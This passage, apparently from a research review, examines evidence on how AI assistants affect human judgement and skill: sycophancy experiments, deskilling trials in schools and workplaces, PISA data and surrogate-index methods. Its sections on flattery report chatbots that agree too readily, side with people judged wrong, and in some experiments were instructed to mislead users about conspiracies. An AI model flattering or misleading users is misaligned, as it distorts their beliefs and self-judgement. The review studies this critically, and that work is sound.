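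Almost all of that decline was in spotting fakes, while accuracy on real items stayed about the same. People got worse at telling real items from fake ones. If they had simply become more trusting, they should also have recognised more of the real items.

The study can't show that the chatbot caused the decline, because no group did the same tasks for four weeks without it. Boredom could have had the same effect. The researchers had also removed the six items that the chatbot misjudged in testing, so it was reliable on the rest, and the study provides little evidence about people who use an assistant that makes mistakes.

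MIT Media Lab's *Does using AI help us learn or just get quick answers?* emphasises that people tended to do better alone after the chatbot had asked them guiding questions, and worse after it had given away the answer. That fits the older research on practice, but these are correlations from a small sample. The correlation between guiding questions and later accuracy on fakes was 0.29, and the researchers looked at 21 kinds of conversational move, so a few correlations of that size could appear by chance. A trial that randomly assigned people to one style or the other would be much more convincing.

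### What flattery does to judgement

In the conspiracy and news experiments, the chatbots had instructions to change people's minds. An ordinary assistant may instead agree too readily, as ChatGPT did before OpenAI withdrew its flattering update. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje et al., 2025) compared agreeable and disagreeable chatbots in three experiments with 3,285 people and four political topics. Short conversations with agreeable chatbots made people's views more extreme and made people more certain of them, while conversations with disagreeable chatbots reduced both. People preferred the agreeable chatbots and thought them unbiased, but considered the disagreeable ones highly biased.

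One-sided facts caused most of the shift in views, while validation made the conversations enjoyable. A company could therefore remove the compliments from its assistant and still leave users overconfident if the assistant kept presenting one-sided facts. It could also keep a friendly tone and add the missing facts, though people might enjoy the result less if they felt contradicted.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, studied personal quarrels. They first gave 11 AI models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong, but on average the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases.

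In one of the later experiments by Cheng and colleagues (2025), 800 people each discussed a real conflict from their own lives with either a flattering or a non-flattering model. Those who used the flattering model rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale, and were 10% less willing to take steps such as apologising. Yet they rated the quality of its answers 9% higher, according to an earlier version of the paper. They also trusted it more and were more inclined to use it again. In a separate experiment with invented quarrels, flattery had much the same effect whether people thought the advice came from a person or an AI.

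These results are good evidence that flattery changes people's judgement of themselves, but weaker evidence that it makes that judgement wrong. The Reddit verdicts reflect the norms of the people who vote there, and nobody had judged who was right in the 800 private conflicts. Some of the people in those conflicts may have been in the right, and the non-flattering model may have led a few of them to apologise when they had done nothing wrong.

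### Questions with no agreed answer

This view is hardest to apply to quarrels and politics, because that is where people most disagree about what counts as accurate. Researchers can often separate the facts from the values. Whether a higher minimum wage reduces employment is partly a factual question, though the answer is still disputed. How many lost jobs would be acceptable in exchange for higher pay is a question of values, so a Brier score can't grade the answers.

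Flattery can make beliefs less accurate even when nobody knows the answer. Suppose half of an assistant's users think there is a 60% chance that a particular rise would cost jobs, and the other half think there is a 40% chance. If it does cost jobs, their Brier scores are 0.16 and 0.36, an average of 0.26. If it doesn't, the scores swap and the average is the same. Now suppose the assistant agrees with everyone, and the two halves move to 80% and 20%. The average worsens to 0.34, whichever side is right. A company could therefore detect this harm by checking whether people on both sides become more certain after using the assistant. The exact figures depend on the two groups being equal in size and equally far from 50%, and on the question having a true answer.

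Several proposals go further and try to measure the quality of a person's thinking directly. One is to ask people to state the other side's case. Someone who opposes a wage rise would write the best argument for it without AI. Supporters would then read it among arguments from their own side and guess which writer was an opponent. If the supporters did no better than chance, the writer understands their case. This would be a good test of an assistant that claims to broaden its users' views. But someone can learn to recite the other side's arguments without taking them seriously, and can argue well for a false view, such as that the earth is flat.

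Researchers can also check whether people's answers stay consistent when the wording changes. They might tell some people that a treatment saves 90 patients in 100 and others that 10 in 100 die, or attribute the same policy to different parties. If an assistant makes people think about the substance, such changes should affect their answers less. But a dogmatist who gives the same answer to everything is also consistent, so the test has to include some changes that should affect the answer, such as lowering the number of patients saved to 60.

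A third proposal is to ask people, weeks later, whether they endorse the way their minds changed. This respects their own values, which is attractive when no outsider can claim to know the answer. However, people can't report an error they haven't noticed, and many forget what they used to think. It would be better to show them their earlier answer, the conversation and the strongest points the assistant left out, then ask again. The corrections in the 2026 conspiracy experiments worked somewhat like this, and people's beliefs fell sharply once they learned that the model had misled them.

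### Who decides what is true

Defenders of user choice, who don't want a company to impose one standard of good thinking, can add that experts have sometimes been wrong about important things. People who favour measuring accuracy can answer much of this objection by using questions that time will settle, or by having both sides of a dispute agree beforehand on what would settle it. They can also give credit for appropriate uncertainty, since a person who puts a claim at 70% loses little if the experts later change their minds. But forecasts cover only part of what people want to know, because no future event will settle questions such as who started an old family quarrel.

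Those who prefer to test unaided ability object that someone can hold a true belief simply because a machine told them to. People in the MIT study often had the right answer after talking to the chatbot, but they were no better at judging new items. A defender can reply that people take most of their true beliefs from others, including nearly everything they know about medicine, and that this is fine when the source is reliable. That is reasonable, but it makes accuracy depend on the source, so a company should also test what people believe when the assistant is wrong. Users may find such errors hard to notice. McVerry (2026), in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, reports that people trusted a chatbot more when it was more conversational, even when its information was badly wrong.

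A change in beliefs may also make little difference to what people do. In the experiments that argued for and against conspiracy theories, participants wrote mock social media posts. The accurate model greatly improved the posts and the misleading one had little effect, although both changed private beliefs by similar amounts. A company that cares about what its users spread has to measure that as well.

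Average accuracy also counts trivial and serious errors equally, as a joint score does. Researchers can reduce this problem by drawing questions from decisions users are facing and giving more weight to those with serious consequences. Someone must then choose the weights, though users could do much of this by saying beforehand which decisions they would most regret getting wrong.

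## Does help now leave people less able afterwards?

Evaluators who test unaided ability and those who test the person and the tool together could usually recommend the same product if help never made people less able later. They disagree when help raises people's scores now but lowers their later unaided scores, as Assistant A's did in the invented trial. Researchers have looked for this pattern in dozens of randomized trials, and their results range from clear losses to clear gains.

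Most of these trials can't show that anyone lost a skill they already had. They compare people who practised with AI to people who practised without it, so a lower score usually means that the AI group learned less, or tried less hard on the test. People in that group may still be more skilled than they were at the start.

### Assistants that give the answer

The best-known example of a loss of ability comes from Turkish high schools. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which about 1,000 pupils practised mathematics in four 90-minute sessions over a semester and took exams without AI. During practice, some pupils used an ordinary chat window with OpenAI's GPT-4. Others used the same model, instructed to give hints based on teachers' guidance and not to give the solution. A control group had no AI.

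The ordinary version raised scores on the practice problems by 48%, but its users scored 17% lower than the control group on the exam. The hint-giving version raised practice scores by 127%, but its users' exam scores were not detectably different from the control group's, so they had apparently learned no more. A school that looked only at practice scores would have ranked the control group last of the three. According to *Designing Against Deskilling*, the pupils who had used the ordinary version did not realise that they had fallen behind.

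Liu and colleagues found a smaller loss in their second experiment with fractions. Everyone worked on the last three problems alone, and people who had practised with a chatbot solved 71% of them, compared with 77% for the control group. A third experiment used reading questions from practice material for the SAT, an American college entrance exam. After five questions with or without a chatbot, 168 people answered three more alone. Those who had used the chatbot got 76% right, compared with 89% for the control group, a gap of 0.42 SD. They also skipped 8% of the questions, while the control group skipped 1%.

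The gap probably reflects effort more than skill. People are unlikely to lose reading skill in 15 minutes, and five questions are too few to teach them much about reading. The extra skipping also fits this explanation. Because the experiment was small, the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.7 SD.

Programmers learning something new lost more. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 mostly junior software engineers to complete two tasks with Trio, a library of ready-made code that none of them knew. Some had an AI assistant and the others coded by hand. On a quiz afterwards, the AI group averaged 50% and the others 67%, according to Anthropic, the AI company whose researchers ran the trial. The gap was widest on questions about finding faults in code, a skill people need to check an assistant's work. The AI group finished only about two minutes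 sooner, a difference that chance could easily explain.

The drop is 17 percentage points, not 17% as reported by InfoQ (2026), a news site for software developers. That is a quarter of the control group's score, so it is larger than the 17% drop in the Turkish exam. The estimate is rough because each group had only about 26 people. The observed effect is 0.74 SD, but the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 1.3 SD.

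Two experiments with logic puzzles varied how much the assistant revealed and how much it cost to ask. In both, American graduates used clues to put six objects in order. They worked alone for about eight minutes, then for 20 minutes with or without help, then alone again. The "AI" was a simulated helper that was always right and simply revealed the positions of some objects.

*The Impact of AI Usage and Informativeness on Skill Development* (Wu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a first experiment with 132 people, in which the helper revealed one position to some and three to others. People who could see three positions solved puzzles faster and more accurately while they had help, and did about as well as the control group afterwards. People who could see only one gained nothing at the time and seemed to do worse afterwards. If giving more away always did more harm, the group that saw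 three positions should have done worse. However, chance alone would produce each difference almost one time in ten.

For the second experiment in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026) recruited new participants and kept 124 for the analysis. Participants earned one point for each solved puzzle and lost 0.1 points for each revealed position in one group and 0.18 in another. The group with the smaller deduction asked for help about twice as often. In the final round all the groups were equally accurate, so a test of accuracy alone would have shown no difference. But people who had had the smaller deduction took 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 92 seconds for people who had had no help.

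Every group still improved between the first round and the last. People without help gained 1.95 correct objects per minute, those with expensive help 1.66, and those with cheap help 1.32. Cheap help therefore seems to have slowed people's learning without making them worse than before. When the researchers predicted each person's final score from the middle round, the predictions were on average too high for people who had asked for help and too low for everyone else.

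### Assistants that explain or coach

An ordinary chatbot can also leave people knowing more. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 students at Middlebury College in the United States up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay on it. Students in half of the laboratories could use any AI tool, and about 70% of them used ChatGPT. The others could use Google, Wikipedia and the college library. Everyone then took a short test without help. Nearly all came back about a week later for a longer test and another essay, again without help.

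On the first test, the students with access to AI scored an average of 7.2 percentage points (0.28 standard deviations) higher than the control group, which averaged 56.3%. A week later, their lead was 3.9 points (0.21 standard deviations). That is about half of the original lead in percentage points but three-quarters of it in standard deviations, because scores were less spread out on the second test. The later result is less certain, since chance alone would produce a gap that large about 7% of the time.

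Cheating may explain some of the first gain. More students in the AI group admitted breaking the rules on that test, and leaving out the students who admitted it reduces the gain to 0.15 SD. Neither the supervisors nor the students reported any cheating in the second session, so the later gain doesn't have this problem.

At the end, students estimated how much AI had changed their scores, or would have. Those who had been allowed to use it estimated a gain of 3.0 points, close to the actual 3.9. Those who had not been allowed to use it estimated that it would have added 25.5 points. Experience with the tool seems to have corrected a large error, which is mildly encouraging for people who trust users' judgement. But an average can be accurate even when many individual estimates are wrong.

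An assistant can also leave the whole task to the user and comment on the result. Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2026), in *Practicing with language models cultivates human empathic communication*, asked 968 American adults to comfort an AI model that was playing someone in trouble, such as a person who had just lost a job. Each participant had three four-minute conversations. Between conversations, some received an AI coach's comments on their messages, some watched two videos lasting about a minute and a half in total, some had both, and a control group had neither.

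The coach took no part in the conversations, so each new one tested what people could do alone. Compared with the control group, people with the coach became better at drawing the speaker out (0.59 SD), acknowledging feelings (0.47 SD) and showing that they understood (0.46 SD). They also gave less unwanted advice. Watching 90 seconds of video produced gains between about a third and just over half as large in the first three skills, and reduced unwanted advice as much as the coach did.

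Another AI model scored the conversations, so people may partly have learned to write in ways that AI models score highly. Kumar and colleagues checked this by asking independent raters to pick the more empathic of two conversations, and the raters' choices generally matched the scores. The trial doesn't show whether anyone was a better listener the following week, because all three conversations took place in one session.

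Researchers have also reported gains from teaching programmes built around AI. Contractor and Reyes describe a trial by Kestin and colleagues, who compared an AI tutor with in-class active learning in a college physics course. *Designing Against Deskilling* notes that AI tutors instructed to follow good teaching practice can outperform such classes. In a World Bank trial, De Simone and colleagues studied after-school English sessions in Nigeria, where teachers guided pupils' work with Microsoft's Copilot. These trials are evidence about whole courses, because the physics students could choose how long to spend and the Nigerian pupils had help from a teacher as well as a chatbot.

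Even a carefully designed AI tutor may not improve learning. In a trial with 6,997 American pupils in grades 6 to 8 (ages 11 to 14), Oreopoulos and colleagues added an AI tutor to the pupils' mathematics software. The tutor gave hints and explanations, but it slowed pupils down, so they completed fewer questions, and overall it did not improve their scores on a later test. The trial is included in a November 2026 review by Walker, Fesler and colleagues at Stanford University.

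### Telling people what they have handed over

An assistant's designers could try to influence whether people ask for hints or answers while keeping both available. *Designing Against Deskilling* tested this in August 2026 with 704 British adults, who practised ten fraction problems and then solved six new ones alone. A control group had no AI. Everyone else had an assistant that gave general guidance unless they explicitly asked for the answer.

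After each problem, some of the people with the assistant also received a short message describing how they had used it and what that meant for their own practice, and suggesting something to notice in the next problem. Others earned points according to how much they had done themselves. A correct answer earned ten points if they had worked alone or with general guidance, five if they had asked for an intermediate result, and one if they had asked for the full answer.

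| Group | Practice problems on which people asked for the full answer | Test problems solved alone |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 65% |
| Assistant only | 18% | 62% |
| Assistant and feedback | 13% | 67% |
| Assistant and points for effort | 15% | 58% |
| Assistant, feedback and points | 10% | 64% |

Feedback roughly halved the odds that someone would ask for an answer and raised their odds of solving a test problem by about 50%. This brought people back to about the control group's level, but not clearly above it. The points made people use the assistant less but did not improve their test scores.

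The evidence for feedback is promising but not strong. The researchers decided in advance to use one-sided tests, which look for an effect only in the predicted direction. With the more common two-sided tests, both effects of feedback fall just short of statistical significance.

People who had the assistant without feedback did not do significantly worse than the control group, but this result is compatible with the loss of 0.20 SD that Liu and colleagues found. They scored three percentage points lower than the control group, or about 0.09 SD, and with groups of this size the true effect could plausibly be anything from a loss of 0.3 SD to a gain of 0.1 SD. The loss may also have been smaller this time because fewer than 40% of the people in this group ever asked for a full answer. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, 61% of the people with the chatbot said they had used it mainly to get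 answers.

### Do hints protect people, or do stronger people ask for hints?

Liu and colleagues asked the people who had the chatbot how they had used it. The pretest figures below are approximate because they come from each group's final score and its average change.

| How people used the chatbot | Number | Pretest | Final test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly for answers | 189 | 76% | 65% |
| For hints or clarification | 82 | 71% | 76% |
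| Not at all | 37 | 78% | 89% |
| Control group, with no chatbot | 277 | 76% | 77% |

People who asked for hints did much better than people who asked for answers, although they had done no better on the pretest. The people who ignored the chatbot did best of all, beating the control group by 12 percentage points, even though the chatbot can't have taught them anything. They were probably better at hard fractions than the average participant, or more determined, in ways that three easy pretest problems didn't reveal. People who asked for hints may also have been more determined than those who asked for answers, and might have done better whatever the chatbot gave them, so the comparison doesn't show that hints protect people's skills.

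Because the trial assigned people at random, it is safer to compare everyone who had the chatbot with the control group. Those with the chatbot scored six points lower on average. If having it made no difference to the 12% who ignored it, the average loss among the other 88% was 6 ÷ 0.88, or about seven points. The trial can't show how that loss divides between people who wanted answers and people who wanted hints.

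The same problem affects other trials. InfoQ reports that in Shen and Tamkin's trial, programmers who asked the AI about concepts scored 65% or more on the quiz, while those who had it write their code scored below 40%. The programmers chose how to use the AI themselves. At Middlebury, students who had AI do the work for them wrote much better essays than the control group at first (1.50 SD) and slightly worse ones a week later (0.14 SD). Only 9% of the students who used AI, six or seven people, used it this way.

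Some researchers try to solve the problem by matching people who began at the same level. In the first puzzle experiment, Wu and colleagues paired each of the 24 heaviest users of help with someone who started out equally fast and accurate but never asked for help. In the last round, the heavy users placed an average of 4.15 of six objects correctly, compared with 4.99 for their partners. The two groups may still have differed in patience in ways the first round didn't measure.

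A better solution is to choose people at random and steer them towards one style of use. Contractor and Reyes found six experiments that did this while everyone used the same AI tool. In four, people steered towards doing more of the thinking later scored higher on tests. The gain was 0.13 to 0.14 SD when pupils had to take notes, 0.18 SD for the hint-giving version in Turkey, 0.22 SD with written guidance and 0.78 SD with a structured sequence of prompts. In the fifth, a tutor that guided students step by step did no better than ChatGPT. In the sixth, written guidance stopped some students from pasting in their questions but did not raise their exam scores.

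So the way people use an assistant probably affects what they learn. Liu and colleagues found a gap of 0.30 SD between their two kinds of chatbot user. Three of the four gains are smaller than that, which suggests that part of the gap came from differences between the people rather than from how they used the chatbot.

### Why the trials disagree

The table compares the main results. Differences are between the group with AI and the comparison group, on tests without AI.

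| Trial | What the AI did | What the comparison group did | When the test took place | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues, ordinary version | Gave answers | The same practice | After practice | 17% lower |
| Bastani and colleagues, hint version | Gave hints | The same practice | After practice | None detected |
| Liu and colleagues, second experiment | Gave answers | The same practice | Immediately | −0.20 SD |
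| Liu and colleagues, reading | Gave answers | The same practice | Immediately | −0.42 SD |
| Shen and Tamkin | Wrote or explained code | The same tasks by hand | After the tasks | −0.74 SD |
| *Designing Against Deskilling*, assistant only | Gave guidance, and answers on request | The same practice | Immediately | −0.09 SD, not significant |
| Contractor and Reyes | Explained or wrote, as students chose | The same task with web search | Immediately, then after a week | +0.28 SD, then +0.21 SD |
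| Kumar and colleagues | Commented on people's attempts | The same practice without comments | Same session | +0.46 to +0.59 SD on three skills |

The losses mostly come from trials in which the AI could do the same task people were later tested on. Someone who gets the answers to 11 fraction problems misses the practice of solving them. At Middlebury, students were tested on facts but often used ChatGPT for the writing. They spent as long on the task as the control group, but spent less of that time writing and more of it reading and searching. Kumar and colleagues' coach did none of the work for its users. This explanation is incomplete, though, because the Middlebury students' unaided essays were no worse a week later and may have been better.

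The results also depend on what chatbot use is compared with. In England, Kreijkes and colleagues had 344 pupils aged 14 and 15 study two texts. Those who took notes, with or without a chatbot, understood and remembered more than those who used only the chatbot, although the pupils preferred the chatbot. In Germany, Fischer and colleagues found that university students learned more economics with a chatbot than with only a textbook. Walker and colleagues summarise both results, which could be true of the same chatbot.

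The Turkish trial suggests that an assistant should give hints by default, but another trial in the Stanford review suggests otherwise. Cao and colleagues gave 199 American college students AI feedback on practice tasks. Students who immediately received the correct answer and an explanation did better on the later test than students who first had to work through encouragement and hints. An answer may do less harm when it corrects an attempt than when it replaces one. That is still uncertain, because another trial in the review found no significant learning benefit from making students try a task before they could use AI.

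Prior skill seems to matter, but not always in the same direction. In the last round of the first puzzle experiment, the gap between stronger and weaker solvers was wider among people who had been able to see three positions (5.19 against 2.63 correct objects per minute) than among people without help (4.82 against 3.36). The stronger solvers had asked for help later and less often. Contractor and Reyes cite a trial in which, after using a drafting assistant, senior patent lawyers wrote better without AI but junior lawyers did not, and another in which adults with little education kept some of their gains.

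Beginners may need more direct help than designers expect, because a novice who doesn't know what is wrong with a paragraph can't fix it by reflecting on it. Fan describes a semester-long trial with 329 students. Those who received only questions meant to make them reflect on their work revised it 12% of the time, compared with 28% for those who also received direct advice.

Testing people right after they lose access to a chatbot could exaggerate both losses and gains, because annoyance at losing it and the memory of a clear explanation may both fade by the next day. Only one result in the table, Contractor and Reyes', shows what happened after a week, and by then the gain had shrunk.

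All these explanations come from comparing trials that differ in many ways at once. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education* tested such explanations across studies of university students and found no significant differences by subject, length of use, type of task, platform or version of the model. These factors may matter little, or there may have been too few comparable studies to tell.

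### How much the evidence can bear

The broadest review of the trials comes from AI Hub for Education, a Stanford project that had collected 1,686 papers by the end of June 2026. Only 52 met the reviewers' standard for showing cause and effect, up from 20 in the March edition, *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (Fesler, Martinez and colleagues, 2026). Of the 52, 42 concern AI that students use. Walker and colleagues conclude that AI is more likely to help students learn when they use it to understand new material than when they use it to produce work, but that neither use consistently improves learning.

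The reviewers list several weaknesses in their review. Most of the papers they collected are preprints, which other researchers have not formally reviewed, and the AI model that did the first round of screening may have rejected good studies. Most of the new trials took place in universities, not schools. A few American trials found that gains lasted from three days to a week, but the reviewers found no evidence on whether they last much longer.

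Walker and colleagues describe each trial's result but don't calculate an average. Contractor and Reyes averaged the results of 14 studies other than their own and found a gain of 0.19 SD, with a plausible range of 0.08 to 0.29 SD. This is good evidence against the claim that AI generally makes people learn less, but a particular assistant could still do harm. Turkish pupils fell behind with one version of GPT-4 and not with another.

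Averages like this can also be too high because of publication bias: researchers and journals are more likely to publish striking results than dull ones. Fan describes an analysis of AI in mathematics education that found an average gain of 0.42 SD but also signs of substantial publication bias. If the missing studies mostly found no gain, the true average is lower.

Small samples make the bias worse. According to Fan, only 21% of the 56 studies in one review had enough participants to meet minimum standards of statistical power, which is the chance of detecting a real effect. Suppose an assistant truly lowers scores by 0.2 SD and many teams test it with 26 people in each group. A team will get a statistically significant result only if its estimate is at least about 0.55 SD. If only those teams publish, readers will think the harm is nearly three times as large as it is. The bias could exaggerate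 both harms and benefits, because a trial showing that chatbots weaken students is at least as newsworthy as one showing that they teach well.

The strongest evidence of harm from answer-giving assistants comes from the large samples in the Turkish schools and in Liu and colleagues' second experiment. The losses there are smaller than those Shen and Tamkin found. The evidence of gains is thinner for ordinary chatbots than for coaching, because the chatbot evidence depends heavily on one trial of 211 students at a selective college. A company should expect an assistant that gives answers during practice to reduce what people learn from practising, probably by a modest amount. It shouldn't assume that switching to hints will produce a gain, because in Turkey the hints appear only to have prevented a loss.

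### A trial that could settle the question

Fan proposes linking people's records of AI use, with their consent, to separate tests of what they can do alone, while randomly varying whether the AI gives answers, hints, feedback or an evaluation. A trial of this kind could settle the question for one skill at a time. For judging statistical claims, researchers could randomly assign people to four groups for a semester:

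- The assistant gives the answer whenever people ask.
- The same assistant gives hints first and the answer only if people are still stuck.
- People must submit an attempt, and the assistant then gives the answer and comments on what they wrote.
- People have web search and ordinary course materials but no AI.

Everyone would take a supervised test before the semester, a week after it, and several months later. The researchers would record speed and skipped questions as well as right answers.

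By the usual formula, such a trial would need to recruit about 1,780 people per group, or 7,100 in all. This assumes that the effect on people who use the assistant is 0.15 SD, that 70% of people use it, as at Middlebury, and that one person in five misses the later test. Adjusting for baseline scores could cut the number needed by about half.

The researchers could deal with the selection problem by also randomizing the help within each person. One student's assistant might give answers on claims about medicine and hints on claims about crime, and another's might do the reverse. Each student would then be compared with themselves, so if students later did better on the subjects where they had received hints, their ability or determination could not explain the difference.

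If the first group did worse than the web-search group months later and the third did not, the company could keep the assistant and change when it gives answers. If all four groups did about equally well, and the trial was large enough to rule out a loss that mattered, people who prefer to measure the person and the tool together would have little reason to worry about this skill. If every group with AI did worse, even the one that had to attempt each problem first, people who wanted to keep the skill would need to practise without an assistant some of the time.

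## Do short experiments predict skill months later?

Only one of the trials compared above tested people a week or more later, but people may use assistants for years. Small losses could accumulate because later learning builds on earlier learning, as algebra does on fractions. Losses could also fade, since people may learn to ask for explanations instead of answers, teachers may set work that a chatbot can't easily do, and someone who learned a skill slightly less well may catch up when a job requires it.

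Researchers can study long-term effects by letting people use an assistant briefly and testing what they retain months later, or by following people who keep using one. Most of the worry is about continued use, but almost all the long studies of it are observational, meaning the researchers didn't decide who used AI.

### A surprise test after 45 days

Barcaui (2025) randomly assigned 120 students to study either with an unrestricted chatbot or in traditional ways. According to Fan, the chatbot users scored 11 percentage points lower on a surprise test 45 days later. Annoyance at losing a chatbot can't explain a gap that long afterwards, so at least some of the losses in short trials are probably real.

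But researchers can't tell from a single measurement whether a gap is growing or shrinking. The trial was also small. With 60 people in each group, researchers can reliably detect only differences of about half a standard deviation or more, and small trials that find an effect tend to exaggerate its size.

### Thirty months in Chinese schools

The largest study of continued use covers 26,811 pupils in grades 7 to 12 in one county in central China. Strömberg, Lei and Wu (2026), in *The Generative AI Learning Penalty*, combined up to 30 months of school records with a June 2025 survey that asked pupils when they had first used generative AI. They compared the change in each user's scores after they started using AI with the change over the same months among pupils who never used it. This method, called difference-in-differences, works if the two groups' scores would have moved in parallel without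 AI.

The groups had almost identical scores before the users started. Six months later, the users' homework scores were up by 18% and a typical assignment took them 45 minutes instead of 64. But their scores on monthly closed-book exams were down by 20%. The loss was small in the first month and stopped growing after about six months, so a one-month trial would have missed most of it.

Scores on the high school and college entrance exams fell more slowly, taking about two years to reach their full declines of 24% and 18% respectively. Strömberg and colleagues attribute the delay to the entrance exams covering several years of lessons, while monthly exams cover only recent ones. Suppose that pupils forget nothing but learn 20% less of whatever they study with AI, and that an exam covers three years equally. The loss would still grow with time spent using AI, from about 7% of the total score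 for a pupil who started a year before the exam to 20% for one who started three years before.

Among pupils who had used AI for five months, the exam loss fell from about 25% in early 2023 to about 16% by June 2025. The loss also shrank within a fixed group of early users. Pupils or teachers may have been learning to limit the damage, although the AI models were changing over the same period.

The main weakness is that pupils chose when to start using AI. A pupil losing interest in school might have begun using a chatbot and stopped studying in the same month. Strömberg and colleagues reply that only five pupils who weren't using AI ever had their scores fall by 20% within six months. That is a good answer, but it also makes an average loss of 20% surprising. The loss is 1.4 SD, or about half that measured against the spread of scores within a single subject. Even the smaller figure is more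 than three times the loss in Liu and colleagues' second experiment with fractions, although that experiment lasted only 15 minutes.

The starting dates are also uncertain because pupils reported them from memory, though they were told to check when they had registered. Only pupils who started by mid-2023 could have used AI for two years by the 2025 entrance exams. Few pupils in the county were using it that early, so the two-year losses come from an unusual minority.

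### What PISA can show

The Programme for International Student Assessment (PISA), run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), tests 15-year-olds in science, mathematics and reading. More than 760,000 students in 91 countries and economies took the 2025 tests, according to *PISA 2025 Results (Volume I)*. In OECD countries, which are mostly rich, 46% of students used chatbots at least weekly to help them learn. Students who used AI for specific schoolwork, such as summarising or drafting texts, scored about 20 points lower in science than those who didn't, which the OECD equates to about a year of schooling.

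Some readers took this as a judgment on AI. The Star's headline, *School students who use AI get worse test scores, OECD warns* (2026), could easily give that impression. The European Commission's *Friend or foe?* (2026) said PISA had confirmed an experimental finding that constructive use of AI goes with better learning and mechanical use with worse learning.

In its chapter *Student school life and beyond*, however, the OECD warns that the gap does not necessarily mean that AI lowered anyone's science score, and may reflect who uses AI and how. For example, a student who finds a text hard has more reason to ask for a summary. Family background doesn't explain the gap, because students who never used AI for schoolwork tended to come from poorer homes, and poorer students usually score lower.

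The scores also don't fall steadily as use rises. After adjusting for background, students who used AI weekly "to help me learn" scored about as well as those who never used it that way. Daily users scored lower, but so did students who used it twice a month or less. If every use did a little harm, the occasional users should have scored higher than the weekly ones. Because PISA tests each student only once, it can't show whether anyone's skill changed after they started using a chatbot.

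### Supervised scores on a mathematics platform

In *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, Rismanchian and colleagues used records from the mathematics platform ALEKS to compare word problems, which students can paste into a chatbot, with problems that require manipulating an on-screen graph. Over the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, college students' time on word problems fell by 27% relative to graph problems. The drop was 31% in high school and 9% in middle school, with no detectable change in grade 5 (ages 10 to 11).

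Those results come from 3.2 million records, but they measure time rather than skill. The evidence on skill comes from only 6,698 answers, which students gave under supervision in a college placement test. The odds of a correct answer to a word problem fell by 25% relative to graph problems, with a plausible range from 2% to 44%. If students used to get 60% of word problems right, that fall would take them to about 53%. In unsupervised tests the odds rose by 85%, which would take them from 60% to about 74%.

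Rismanchian and colleagues argue that AI use is the only explanation they can find for the whole pattern. It probably explains the rise in unsupervised scores, since students could ask a chatbot during the test. The fall in supervised scores could have a separate cause, such as weaker reading. Word problems take more reading than graphs do, and 15-year-olds' reading scores in PISA fell especially steeply between 2022 and 2025.

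The researchers also had no record of who used AI, and they measured study time in one group of students but analysed test answers from another. Four of the five researchers work for McGraw Hill, which owns ALEKS, though a decline in what its students know doesn't flatter the company. Even if AI caused the decline, the records cover different students in each quarter, so they can't show whether one person's loss grows over the years.

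Supervision also matters when a study finds no decline in performance. *Three Years with Classroom AI in Introductory Programming* (2026) found no significant change in assignment scores across successive years of a university course, and final grades stayed broadly similar. But students could resubmit each assignment until their program passed every test, so the scores would probably have stayed high even if students had learned less.

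### People who already have the skill

Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied doctors who had learned to perform colonoscopies before AI arrived, so a decline in their performance would be a loss of skill and not just slower learning. In colonoscopies done without AI, the share in which these doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% before their hospitals introduced AI to 22.4% afterwards.

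Trattner points out that a before-and-after comparison doesn't separate the effect of AI from anything else that changed. For instance, doctors might have begun using AI on the patients most likely to have growths, leaving fewer to find in the other patients.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues' study of call-centre workers suggests the opposite. When their AI assistant broke down, workers who had been using it still handled chats faster than before they got it. Breakdowns are a useful test because nobody chooses when they happen. But the workers had also gained experience in the meantime, so this comparison has much the same weakness as the colonoscopy study.

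Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, cites both studies and adds evidence on competitive programmers. He followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming practice and contests, from 2018 to 2025. He had no record of their AI use, so he looked for signs of it in their practice: more problems solved at the first attempt, fewer attempts per solved problem and fewer rapid retries after an error.

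Most of the users had never reached the finals of the two big international contests that ban AI. Among them, those who showed these signs one standard deviation more strongly after ChatGPT's release gained about 18 fewer rating points, or 6% of the average gain. There was no clear link among users who had reached those finals. Among finalists in the university contest who had taken up programming contests since AI coding tools arrived, a bigger shift towards AI-style practice went with higher team scores, though chance alone would produce a link that strong about 5% of the time.

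Yao suggests that the qualifying rounds, which also ban AI, filter out people who let it replace their practice. This is plausible, but a study of finalists alone would then make AI look good for everyone, because it would leave out the people AI had harmed. The signs are also ambiguous, since a programmer who is improving will also solve more problems at the first attempt. Codeforces contests are unsupervised, so some of the rating gains may come from using AI during the contests.

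Averages can hide a similar split in randomized trials. In the three-month trial with patent lawyers, the junior lawyers gained nothing on average, but Yao notes that more of them did either well or badly than in the control group. A longer trial could show whether the gap between those who did well and those who did badly keeps growing.

### Predicting the long run with a surrogate index

Companies rarely want to wait years before deciding on a product. In *The Surrogate Index* (2019), the economists Susan Athey, Raj Chetty, Guido Imbens and Hyunseung Kang proposed a way to estimate a long-run effect from several short-run results. It requires older records that contain both. Researchers use them to work out which short-run results go with which long-run ones, then apply that relationship to the people in a new trial:

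long-run effect = average predicted outcome with the product − average predicted outcome without it

In symbols, S stands for the short-run results, X for what people were like at the start, and Y for the long-run outcome. The index h(S, X) is the average Y among people in the older records who had those values of S and X. If T marks the group with the product and C the control group, then:

long-run effect = average of h(S, X) in T − average of h(S, X) in C

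The method's central assumption is that the product affects long-run results only through the short-run results in S, so two people with the same S and X must have the same expected long-run result whether or not they used the product. The method also assumes that the link between short-run and long-run results is the same in the older records as in the trial.

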